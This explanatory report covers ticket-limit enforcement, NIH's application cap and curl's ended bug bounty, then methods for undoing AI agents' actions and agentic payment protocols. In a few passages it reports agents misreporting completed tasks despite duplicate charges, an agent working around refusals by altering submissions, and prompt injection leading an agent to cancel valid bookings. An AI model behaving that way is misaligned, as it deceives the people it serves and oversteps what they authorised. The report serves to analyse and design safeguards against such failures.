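The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits or its rules on the order of purchases. It also bans anyone who took part in the bypass, or should have known about it, from selling tickets obtained that way. The law applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

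The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the FTC had enforced the law only once before March 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order on ticket sales. In that first action, against three New York brokers, the FTC obtained a judgment of more than $31 million but required them to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

| Case | Main allegation | State of the case |
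|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, August 2025 | Used more than 13,000 accounts to exceed ticket limits | Judge refused to dismiss it in April 2026 |
| Live Nation and Ticketmaster, September 2025 | Knowingly let brokers exceed limits and profited from resale | Judge refused to dismiss it in September 2026, and the parties are now exchanging evidence |
| Elite Events, July 2026 | Exceeded limits at more than 2,400 events | Settled for $10.7 million, of which the defendants pay $300,000 |
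| REPS & Co., October 2026 | Bought 18.5 million tickets since 2022, evading Ticketmaster's limits | Filed on 15 October 2026 |

Key Investment Group argued that the Act did not apply to it because it did not use bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument because the Act applies to "any person" and does not mention bots. This wording is sensible because an enforcer has to show that someone evaded the limit, but doesn't have to prove whether software, an AI agent or a hired worker clicked the button.

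The broker also argued that it had not circumvented anything because Ticketmaster condoned its conduct. The FTC's own case against Ticketmaster gives this argument some support, since the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster executives chose to "turn a blind eye". Russell held that the Act applies regardless of how strictly a seller enforces its policy, and left the factual dispute for later. It is also unclear how many tickets the broker bought. The FTC's press release gives a figure of at least 379,776 in just over a year, while Russell's summary of the complaint gives more than 107,265 over 14 months.

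Key Investment Group has also brought a constitutional challenge. A judge refused to end it, and in May 2026 the FTC asked him to reconsider, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, says it enforces its limits and isn't responsible for what brokers do (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). In October it called the FTC's case a "perversion" of the Bots Act (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). If the court agrees with the FTC, sellers may have to try to enforce the limits they post.

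Penalties have been small compared with the money involved. Elite Events and its owners must pay $300,000, about 9% of the $3.5 million in profit that the FTC alleged. The FTC says they owe the full $10.7 million if they lied about their finances. The settlement also permanently bars them from using multiple accounts or network addresses to get around ticket limits. The ban may matter more than the fine, but the FTC can seek a ban only after it has found the broker.

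Using an AI agent to buy tickets is not in itself a violation. An agent that buys four tickets through its user's own account has not exceeded a limit of four, though it might still break the law if it bypassed a measure that enforces the order in which people buy. If the agent opened a second account without telling the user, the user would probably not owe a civil penalty, because the penalty requires actual knowledge or circumstances that imply it, but the seller could still cancel the tickets.

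Ticket limits also cause problems for people who don't plan to resell. Until August 2025, Ticketmaster's policy allowed it to cancel orders over the limit that shared a name, billing address or card number, and to refund the ticket price without the fees. Two housemates who each bought six tickets could have looked like one person with two accounts. A scout leader who needs 20 seats can't get them honestly under a limit of eight, so a seller should offer group bookings with a name for each seat.

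### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, can count people more reliably than a ticket seller can, because universities and other institutions submit most of its applications and vouch for the researchers they name. A researcher therefore can't pass as two people by opening a second email account.

NIH now accepts at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. It announced the limit on 17 July 2025 and applied it from the 25 September deadline, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count towards the limit, but training grants and conference grants do not.

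NIH (2025) reports evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. It does not say how it established the role of AI or how many investigators submitted that many, only that relatively few average more than six applications a year.

A per-person limit works well when a few people submit far more than everyone else. Suppose that, of 1,000 investigators, 990 submit two applications each and ten submit 40 each. A limit of six cuts the total from 2,380 to 2,040, or 14%, and affects only those ten people. If AI instead leads every investigator to submit three applications rather than two, the total rises to 3,000 and the same limit removes none.

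The investigators affected by the cap may have good reasons to apply often. If each application has a 10% chance of success and the results are independent, six applications give a 47% chance of at least one grant, while ten give 65%. Researchers whose salaries depend on grants lose more under the cap when success rates are lower. A researcher who has submitted all six applications by June can't respond to a new funding opportunity in October.

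Counting resubmissions toward the limit is the hardest part to justify, because reviewers often suggest improvements to a promising proposal, and a researcher who follows their advice uses up another place. The limit also covers projects with several principal investigators. If each of them loses one of their six places, they have a reason to leave a colleague off the application or avoid working together.

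The limit protects other applicants, because reviewers are mostly researchers with limited time, and one person's 40 applications leave less of it for everyone else's. It also makes investigators choose their best ideas. NIH could keep these benefits and reduce the harm by exempting one resubmission of any application that reviewers had rated highly.

A laboratory could evade the cap by naming a different colleague as the lead on each application. That is harder than opening an account, because each colleague has to agree to be named and uses up one of their own six applications. But a laboratory with five eligible researchers could still submit 30 applications a year. NIH did not forecast in its notice how many applications the limit would prevent, or explain how it would measure the effect. A useful evaluation would check whether the number of investigators at each laboratory rose as the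 number of applications per investigator fell.

Under the same notice, NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it. Researchers may use AI for limited help. If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant.

This rule is much harder to apply than the cap, which doesn't require detecting AI use. NIH says it uses the latest technology to detect AI-generated text, but it can't tell from the text who had the idea. One researcher may ask AI to write up an original experiment, while another may write up a chatbot's idea by hand. With penalties this severe, a false positive could end an honest researcher's project.

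### When curl stopped paying for bug reports

Unlike NIH, the curl project let anyone with a free account report a security flaw in its widely used open-source program for transferring data. It paid a reward, or bug bounty, for real flaws. People began to submit long AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and the maintainers had to check each one.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, estimates that 30% to 70% of submissions were of this kind, though he says the exact rate is hard to assess. He says this did not happen two years earlier, and that people also write bad reports without AI.

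He tried several other remedies before ending the rewards. According to LWN, requiring reporters to declare their use of AI on a form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. A strict cap would have had the same weakness as the bans, because c in the formula above was close to zero.

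The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. Suppose a reward is $500 and an AI-written report has a 1% chance of being right. Each report is then worth $5 on average to the sender, who may spend only a few minutes on it. If a maintainer needs half an hour to check each report, the project spends 50 hours on average to find one real flaw. Without the reward, the sender has no financial reason to submit reports, however many accounts they can open.

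But Stenberg notes that many reporters sincerely believe they have found a flaw, because they can't tell when the AI is wrong. They may keep reporting without a reward. His estimate also doesn't compare reports before and after January, so it can't show how much the change helped.

The project remained open to AI. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg has seen over 100 useful reports that people prepared with help from AI and that resulted in fixes. If curl could have enforced a ban on AI-written reports, it would have missed some real fixes. Stenberg also works with companies that make AI code-analysis tools. In May 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of its Project Glasswing.

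Ending the bounty is hardest on skilled people who find many real flaws. They lose the income even if they never sent a bad report, and some may move to projects that still pay. A cap would let them keep earning rewards but could delay their later reports, which is dangerous if one describes a serious flaw.

NIH and a benefits office can't follow curl's example, because the grant or benefit is the purpose of the service. A ticket seller could partly follow it by checking names at the door and allowing resale only at the original price. Brokers would then have little to gain from extra accounts, but a fan who fell ill could no longer simply give the ticket to a friend.

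A project that wants to keep its bounty could use a token bucket that penalizes only invalid reports. A new reporter might start with one token, and each report would use one. If a maintainer confirms the flaw, the reporter would immediately get the token back along with a second one. If the report is invalid, the token would come back after a month. Someone with 15 real flaws could soon report several at a time, while someone sending invented ones would have to wait a month or open a new account after each report.

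Because accounts are free, the project would still need to require something for each new one. It could ask for a small deposit and return it unless the report was plainly invented, or let an established contributor vouch for the newcomer. Some honest people can't pay a deposit and don't know any contributors, so the project should accept their reports in a slower, unpaid queue.

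## Two-phase commit, sagas and the undoing of agents' actions

A limit per person doesn't help someone whose only application is wrong or half finished. Database engineers have developed methods for both problems, and a building permit application illustrates them.

Suppose a resident who wants to extend a kitchen asks an agent to apply to the council. The agent pays a £180 fee through a payment company, uploads the plans to the council's archive, and books an inspection with an outside firm. When the plans arrive, the council's server emails the neighbours. The agent might fail halfway because the firm has no inspections available, or it might finish but have uploaded plans for the wrong house.

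### Transactions and two-phase commit

A transaction is a group of actions that takes effect completely or not at all. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds everyone or no one. A database can achieve this by keeping a log of each record's old and new values. If a transaction fails, the database restores the records from the old values. Other transactions can't see a transaction's changes until it commits.

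This works inside the council's own database, but the permit also involves the payment company and the inspection firm. Two-phase commit extends the all-or-nothing rule to several systems. Gray compares it to a wedding, in which the minister asks both partners for their consent before declaring them married. Slightly simplified, the protocol that Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe would handle the permit like this:

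1. The council's server acts as coordinator and asks the payment company, the archive and the inspection firm to prepare.
2. Each one checks that it can do its part, saves what it needs to finish, and replies that it is prepared. After that, it can't back out on its own.
3. If all three are prepared, the coordinator tells them to commit. If one refuses or doesn't reply in time, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

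The resident therefore pays nothing if the firm has no free inspections. But if the council's server crashes after all three have prepared, they can't tell whether to go ahead. The money and the inspection slot stay locked until someone repairs the server. Gray and Lamport solve this by sharing the decision among several coordinators. With 2F + 1 coordinators, the process can continue after F have failed, so three are enough to tolerate one failure.

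The council should run the coordinator itself. An agent might run on a laptop that the resident closes before the transaction finishes, and a malicious agent could leave the firm's calendar locked on purpose.

Two-phase commit would not catch plans for the wrong house. The payment company, the archive and the firm could all be ready to commit, because none of them knows which house the resident meant.

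### Sagas

A permit application may stay open for weeks while staff check the plans, which is too long to keep other people's records locked. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into shorter ones that commit separately. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating actions make up for the steps already completed.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write a saga as a sequence of steps T, followed if necessary by their compensating actions C in reverse order. For the permit, this is

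T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

| Step | State after the step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay the fee | Fee paid, no plans on file | Refund the fee | Days without the money, and the cost of processing the payment |
| 2. Upload the plans | Plans on file, neighbours emailed | Withdraw the plans and email a correction | Neighbours who have read the first email |
| 3. Book the inspection | Slot taken | Cancel the inspection | Another applicant who had to accept a later date |

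If the third step fails because no inspection slots are available, the council withdraws the plans and then refunds the fee. If the resident discovers after the third step that the plans are for the wrong house, the council can cancel the inspection and then do the same. But it may be better to replace the plans and keep the fee and the slot, since the resident still wants a permit.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the council refunded the fee first and its server then crashed, an inspector might visit a house for an application nobody had paid for.

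A saga avoids long locks, but other people can see and act on its unfinished steps. A neighbour might hire a surveyor to object to an extension that the resident never planned. Two-phase commit would have kept the plans hidden until every participant was ready to commit.

Compensating actions can fail too, for instance if the resident has closed the card account that should receive the refund. Gray suggested that each completed step should log the details of its compensating action, and that as a last resort this action could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". The council needs a member of staff to receive that message.

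### Reservations that lapse

A reservation lies between a lock and a completed booking. In Try-Confirm-Cancel, the inspection firm might hold Tuesday at 10 am for 30 minutes while it waits for the council to confirm or cancel. If the firm hears nothing in that time, it releases the slot. A crash at the council can't block the slot for long, whereas under two-phase commit it could.

However, one reservation can lapse after the council has confirmed another, so the resident might have paid the fee but have no inspection. The council can reduce this risk by obtaining every reservation before confirming any, and by leaving plenty of time to confirm. If a reservation still lapses, the council can refund the fee. A card authorisation similarly reserves money, as the next section explains.

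Some residents will miss the deadline because they need help to read or approve the application. The firm should release only the slot, and the council should keep the draft and the date it arrived so that these residents don't have to start again.

### Requests that arrive twice

If the connection times out when the agent tries to pay the fee, the request may never have arrived, the payment may have succeeded without the reply reaching the agent, or the server may still be processing the request. Trying again may charge the resident twice, but giving up may leave the fee unpaid.

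An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a code that stays the same each time the agent repeats a request. The server stores the code with the result of the first request. If the code arrives again, the server returns that result without charging the card a second time.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials with nine models on simulated services, introducing faults such as timeouts. When an action had succeeded but the reply had not arrived, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of trials, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the server was still processing the request, the check found no sign of the action, and the same models duplicated it in 56% of trials. Li proves that checking alone can't reliably prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

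When every action accepted a key, the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The 28% isn't an estimate of how often agents pay twice in practice, because Li chose the faults. But the drop is good evidence that keys reduce duplicates, since the models faced the same faults with and without keys. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an agent might not tell a resident about a second charge.

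The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent no key the first time or changed the key on the retry. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) likewise concludes that identifiers supplied by the model are not enough. Software can calculate the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses selected fields from the request and, by default, recognises repeats for 24 hours.

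These methods don't depend on the model to keep the key the same, but they can still cause errors. If the key were based only on the resident's name and the amount, the server could treat the fee for a second project as a repeat of the first. If the agent tried again after the time period had ended, the server might charge the resident twice.

A council can avoid both problems by giving each draft an application number and accepting one fee per number. It should reject a repeated request that changes the amount. If an agent tries to open a new draft after a timeout, the server should first show it any recent draft for the same address.

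### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

These methods work only if the council knows which effects it can undo. *POLAR* (2026) gives a definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes what the neighbours know, the council can't reverse an email they have read, even though it can restore every record in its database.

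| Class | What the council can do afterwards | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state | A saved draft that nobody has opened | Let the agent save and delete freely |
| Compensable | Offset the effect, but leave a cost or a trace | A fee or an inspection | Offer an undo window |
| Irreversible | Limit further harm | An email that a neighbour has read | Delay it, and ask the resident first |

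Actions in the middle class vary in how fully they can be compensated. Cancelling an inspection three weeks ahead costs the firm almost nothing, while cancelling as the inspector arrives wastes a morning. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates fully from partially compensable actions, and requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be compensated. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats compensation as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures.

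Gray's rule for actions that the system can't undo, such as dispensing cash, is to postpone them until the transaction commits. In the permit example, the email to the neighbours is the only effect that no compensating action can remove, so the council could follow this rule by waiting to send it until the resident has confirmed the plans. Until then, the upload is reversible as long as nobody else can open the plans. The neighbours' time to object should start when the email goes out, so that the delay doesn't shorten it.

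### What an agent's own software can undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented *GoEX*, an early system for undoing agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a proposed one. GoEX pairs actions with ways to undo them, which either a developer or the language model supplies. If no undo exists, it limits what the agent may do, for example by letting it read email but not send any.

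GoEX is weakest when the model invents the undo action. It tests some of these actions in an isolated copy and records whether they worked, but Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. The paper describes a design and does not measure how often it succeeds. It also suggests that receiving systems offer a dry run, which would show what a submission would do without carrying it out, and a transaction ID, which would let the council find everything that belongs to one application.

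SagaLLM adds a record of completed steps and separate agents that check the plan. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as getting wedding guests to a photo session after an accident slows traffic. Without SagaLLM, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached. A model that loses track of what it has done can't reliably decide what to undo, so ordinary software should keep the record. The tests involved schedules, not real bookings, so they don't show whether a hotel or an inspection firm would accept a cancellation.

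*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested software that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The software makes bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails, but it holds emails until the whole task is ready to commit. In 500 trials where the task failed and the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A saga sent 400, because it sent emails before the task had finished and could not recall them. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 emails when the researchers deliberately labelled emails as reversible.

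In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks and made its calls to other software fail 30% of the time. The agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind when it used Atomix, 53% when it restarted from saved checkpoints, and at most 7% with a saga or any of the other methods. Atomix's lead over checkpoints is a single task, which could be due to chance, but its lead over sagas is much too large for that.

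Other systems restore only what the agent's side controls. *Cordon* (2026) stages changes to files and can roll them back in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier point in the task with a lesson about what went wrong. Neither method would recover a fee the agent has already paid to the council.

| Method | What the agent's software can do alone | What the receiving system must provide |
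|---|---|---|
| Restoring files or an earlier point in the task | All of it | Nothing |
| Delaying a submission or email | All of it, until it sends the message | Nothing |
| Compensating actions | Keep a log and choose the order | A way to cancel, withdraw or refund |
| Idempotency keys | Attach the same key to each attempt | A store of keys and results |
| Reservations and two-phase commit | Ask for them | Holds, confirmations and cancellations |

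Atomix has this limit too. If it releases two held actions and the second fails, it can't recall the first. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that only commit methods built into the services remove the problem.

Software that helps an agent recover from errors can also lead it to take risks. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that retries after a temporary error, then asks the model for an alternative, and only then runs compensating actions. Looking for an alternative makes sense if a hotel is full, but it is dangerous if the council has refused the application, because a reckless agent might change the plans until the form accepts them. The visa applications from Anthropic's model came from a similar workaround. The council's error messages should therefore distinguish temporary faults from refusals, and tell the agent to return to the resident after a refusal.

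### When holds tie up scarce slots

The most practical objection to reservations is that they take slots away from people who are ready to book. If r holds an hour end without a confirmation and each lasts h hours, the average number of slots they tie up is

rh

With 12 abandoned holds an hour, 30-minute holds tie up six slots on average. At the same rate, 24-hour holds would require 288 slots, which is probably more than the firm has.

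Shorter holds solve the problem of forgetful users and faulty agents, but they don't stop someone who renews each hold when it lapses. An agent can block 60 slots with 30-minute holds by sending only 120 requests an hour. The firm could allow one hold per application and make the applicant wait before taking another. The council could also require the plans and the fee before it requests a slot. Blocking all 60 slots would then require 60 applications and £10,800 in fees, even if the council later refunded the money.

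A benefits office can't ask for a fee before it offers an interview, but it can limit each verified person to one open appointment and keep some appointments for people who call or come to the counter. Those people may take longer to confirm, so the office should not apply a short online hold to them.

### When undoing is too easy

Free withdrawal also encourages strategic submissions. A property developer could submit three designs for one site, wait for the reviewers' comments, and then withdraw two of the designs, which would triple the reviewers' work for one building.

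A cancellation charge would discourage this, but it would also punish people for correcting mistakes. If withdrawing wrong plans costs £50, a resident may leave them in the system. The inspector could then waste a visit, which might cost the council more than the charge brings in.

A better rule would make corrections free until a reviewer opens the plans. After that, the council could keep part of the fee to cover the work already done, but refund the full fee for an applicant's first mistake. It could also allow only one active application per property, which would stop the developer from submitting three designs at once but still let a resident whose agent uploaded the wrong plans replace them.

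### When an agent cancels a valid application

Attackers can also misuse an undo function. A neighbour who opposes the extension might direct an agent to cancel the inspection, or use prompt injection to make the resident's own agent do it. The experiments by Li and by Mohammadi and colleagues introduced technical faults but not attackers, so they don't show how well their methods would resist such misuse.

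An honest agent can do similar damage while cleaning up after an error. For example, it might find two inspections under the resident's name and cancel the older one, a valid roof inspection. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* recommends limiting what an agent may change during recovery, and treating the record of a failed attempt as evidence of what happened, not as permission to make changes. The paper does not test this recommendation. The council can apply it by letting a compensating action affect only records with the same application number as the action it undoes.

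Permission to apply should not automatically include permission to cancel. If the resident uses a delegation token, the token can list the two permissions separately. Refunds should go only to the card used for payment, so that an attacker can't profit from cancelling.

The council should also treat a cancellation as a submission with its own undo window. It can notify the resident, using contact details that the agent can't change, and hold the slot for a day in case the resident objects. Other applicants can't book the slot during that day, so this suits an inspection three weeks away better than one tomorrow morning. For the latter, the firm could call the resident before it releases the slot.

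## Purchases by agents: staged checkout and the right to cancel

Card payments already let a shop hold or reverse a purchase, whether a person or an agent placed the order. When a customer pays online, the shop first requests authorisation. The customer's bank checks the card and reserves the money, but doesn't pay it yet. The shop then claims the reserved money, often when it ships the goods. This step is called capture. If the shop doesn't capture the payment in time, typically within about a week, the authorisation lapses.

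Before capture, the shop can void the authorisation, and the bank releases the money. After capture, the shop can only send a refund, a new payment in the opposite direction that may take several days. If the shop refuses, the customer can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop unless the shop can show the charge was valid. In the US, credit card customers have 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error. Refunds and chargebacks are compensating actions, like those in a saga.

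A shop can give customers a day to cancel by authorising the payment immediately and capturing it a day later. A cancellation in that time costs the shop very little because no money has moved. But the customer can't spend the reserved money either, which matters to someone with little in a debit account, so the shop should void the authorisation as soon as the customer cancels. A council could treat a permit fee the same way if it can check the application within a few days, because the authorisation will lapse during a check that takes weeks.

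### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* divides a purchase into these requests from ChatGPT to the shop:

1. **Create.** ChatGPT sends a list of items. The shop opens a checkout session and returns its ID, the prices, the delivery options and any errors, such as an item being out of stock.
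2. **Update.** If the user changes the address or delivery option, ChatGPT sends the change and the shop returns the whole cart with new totals.
3. **Complete.** When the user clicks "Buy", ChatGPT sends a payment token. The shop creates the order and takes payment through its usual provider.
4. **Cancel.** ChatGPT can cancel the session at any time before it is complete. After that, the shop's server refuses the request with error code 405.

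The shop calculates every price, so a model that outputs the wrong price can't change what the user pays. Each request also includes an idempotency key to prevent duplicate orders.

The session holds the purchase open until the third step. After that, the protocol provides no period for undoing it, although the shop may not have captured the money yet. Because ACP leaves authorisation and capture to the shop, the shop can still offer its own cancellation period, but the user has to cancel through the shop's website or customer service. The payment provider Adyen lists the cancel request as optional in its version of the protocol. Shops should support it anyway, since cancelling an unfinished session is the easiest way to correct a mistake.

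OpenAI's documentation also gives agents little help in recognising a purchase they can't undo. Each item in the cart has fields for price, discount and tax, but none for whether the customer can return it. The shop can state this in a text message or link to its policies, but the agent then has to interpret them. A field that marked the item as non-refundable and gave the last date for free cancellation would let ordinary software stop the order and ask the user.

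### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in the same month. It addresses a different problem, how a shop or bank can know what the user authorised. According to AP2's documentation, payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 replaces that click with mandates, which are signed records of the user's permission. It works alongside a checkout protocol and, as the payments company Eco explains, does not move money itself.

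AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two ways to buy. If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the contents.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the user the cart and the payment. This is a screen controlled by ordinary code, because a language model might misreport what the user is approving.
3. The user approves, which creates a signed checkout mandate for the shop and a signed payment mandate for the payment companies.
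4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed, then takes payment. The agent receives a signed receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the signed cart. If someone changes the date of a flight after the user approves it, the hash no longer matches and the airline must reject the order.

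If the user won't be present, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart. The shop and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check the cart against the user's limits. To protect privacy, the agent shows each company only the limits that company needs. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish the task.

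This design enforces the limits in the mandate well, but the shopping agent drafts the mandate from its own understanding of the task. If the user asked for a refundable ticket and the agent left out that condition, the user has to notice that it's missing. People are better at spotting a wrong date than a missing condition, so the trusted surface should always state whether the agent may buy non-refundable items.

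AP2 also has a gap in how it prevents an agent from using one permission twice. It forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This relies on the agent to comply, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Two shops that receive the same mandate may not know about each other. The company that holds the card details is better placed to notice the reuse, so it should record each open payment mandate it accepts and refuse a second purchase under it.

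### What Visa's protocol adds

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and published it in October 2025. The protocol builds on the same request signing as Web Bot Auth. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop, and the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. The agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

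Signed requests help a shop tell a customer's agent from a scraper or a card thief, so the shop may block fewer genuine orders. But a signed request for the wrong flight would still pass the check.

### Versions and use in late 2026

None of these protocols has become the usual way for agents to buy things. ACP got the most publicity at first. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature built on ACP, would start with Etsy sellers and soon extend to more than a million Shopify merchants. In March 2026, Shopify's president said only around a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

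OpenAI stepped back from Instant Checkout that month, explaining in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the feature had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. Walmart's experience may also have discouraged other retailers. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that shoppers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as after following a link to Walmart's website.

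| Protocol | Latest version | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| ACP | 17 April 2026 | About 30 merchants ever sold through Instant Checkout |
| AP2 | 0.2, April 2026 | Endorsements from 60 organisations at launch |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | 25 August 2026 | 26 sites, by one count |

The figure for ACP comes from *ACP*, a page by the web-software company Lumar, which last checked it on 17 November 2026. The page cites the research firm Forrester for the number of merchants and describes ACP's use as declining. The endorsements for AP2 show interest in it but don't show that it has been used for purchases.

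Google launched UCP with Shopify and several large retailers in January 2026. It covers purchases from product search to delivery updates and can include AP2 mandates as an extension. The count of 26 sites comes from *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026). That count probably captures only part of UCP's use, since Target and Walmart switched on checkout in Google's AI products on launch day and Shopify serves millions of shops. *Explaining UCP* also says that a shop and an agent use only the features they both support. If one of them doesn't support mandates, the purchase could go ahead without any, unless the other requires them.

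OpenAI has meanwhile returned to ordinary checkouts. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, gives the company's personal agents, called Dots, a substitute card number for each purchase. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the user first reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues the substitute number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card.

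A shop needs no new protocol to accept this number, but its fraud filter may reject the order. OpenAI asks shops to recognise agents' signed requests and to work with their payment companies to reduce these rejections. For someone who relies on an agent to buy groceries, having an order declined may be worse than having to return one.

Meta and the software company Sierra are developing another standard with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that merchants shouldn't wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. If none does, a shop would do best to build delayed capture and cancellation into its own order system, where they work for every customer.

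### A non-refundable flight on the wrong weekend

Suppose a user in Boston asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Chicago for the weekend of 13 March, for no more than $300. The agent books a non-refundable ticket for the following weekend at $240. This table traces the purchase, assuming the airline and the agent use AP2.

| Stage | Who could stop the order | Evidence | Effect on the user's money |
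|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts the mandate | The user, by noticing that "refundable" is missing | The chat and the signed mandate | None |
| The agent chooses the flight | The operator's software, by comparing the flight with the request | The cart signed by the airline | None |
| The airline checks the mandate | The airline, if the mandate includes the dates or the refund condition | The checkout mandate and receipt | None |
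| The bank authorises payment | Probably nobody, as $240 is within the limit | The payment mandate and receipt | The bank reserves $240 |
| The airline confirms the booking | The user, if there is a right to cancel | The confirmation and its time | The airline returns the fare if the user cancels in time |
| The cancellation period ends | The airline, as a favour, or the bank through a chargeback | All of the above | The user has probably lost $240 |

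A spending limit wouldn't prevent this purchase, because the wrong ticket costs less than the maximum. The best chance to prevent the loss is before payment. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user would have to review and approve the order, and would probably notice the date if the summary included it. The refund condition is easier to miss. OpenAI's description of the approval screen mentions the items, total and card, but not whether the user can get a refund.

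If the user misses the mistake, a chargeback probably won't help. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The user let the agent buy a ticket, so the bank would probably treat the charge as authorised. The user also can't claim that the airline failed to supply the flight it sold. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example of a dispute that the wallet's card protections cover, and notes that businesses keep control of returns.

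In a dispute, AP2's records would help to establish what happened. Someone would check the signatures, recalculate the hash of the cart and confirm that both mandates and both receipts belong to the same purchase. However, the bank may not have all the records. The card network and payment companies hold the payment mandate, but the airline and the agent hold the checkout mandate, which identifies what the agent bought. AP2 doesn't yet specify how the bank would obtain the checkout mandate, how long anyone must keep it or how to resolve the dispute.

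Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, discusses a similar case and concludes that there is no rule yet for who should bear the loss. A signature can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in their interest. Wagman proposes settling the question in advance, for example by assigning the loss to the party that could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. The card industry did something like this when it introduced chip cards and made the party that had not adopted them pay for certain kinds of fraud.

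Under this principle, who should pay for the Boston ticket would depend on what happened to the refund condition. If the signed mandate required a refundable ticket and the airline sold another kind, the airline should pay, because its software had to check every condition it received. If the user gave the condition in the chat and the agent left it out of the mandate, the operator should pay, because it controls how the agent turns a conversation into a mandate and can fix a common error for all its users. If the user never asked for a refundable ticket, the user should bear that part of the risk, as they would when booking the flight themselves.

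Operators would expect false claims from people who changed their minds about a trip. That concern is reasonable, but the chat record would usually show what the user asked for. The operator keeps that record, so it should also give the user a copy. Operators would also object that the user approved the mandate and could have read it. This objection is weaker, since people use an agent partly to avoid reading the fine print.

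Wagman doubts that the companies writing the protocols will settle this, because each would prefer another company to pay. OpenAI currently avoids much of the problem by requiring approval for every purchase. Wagman expects this requirement to end and argues that it should, since an agent that has to ask each time is only "a faster checkout button". *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

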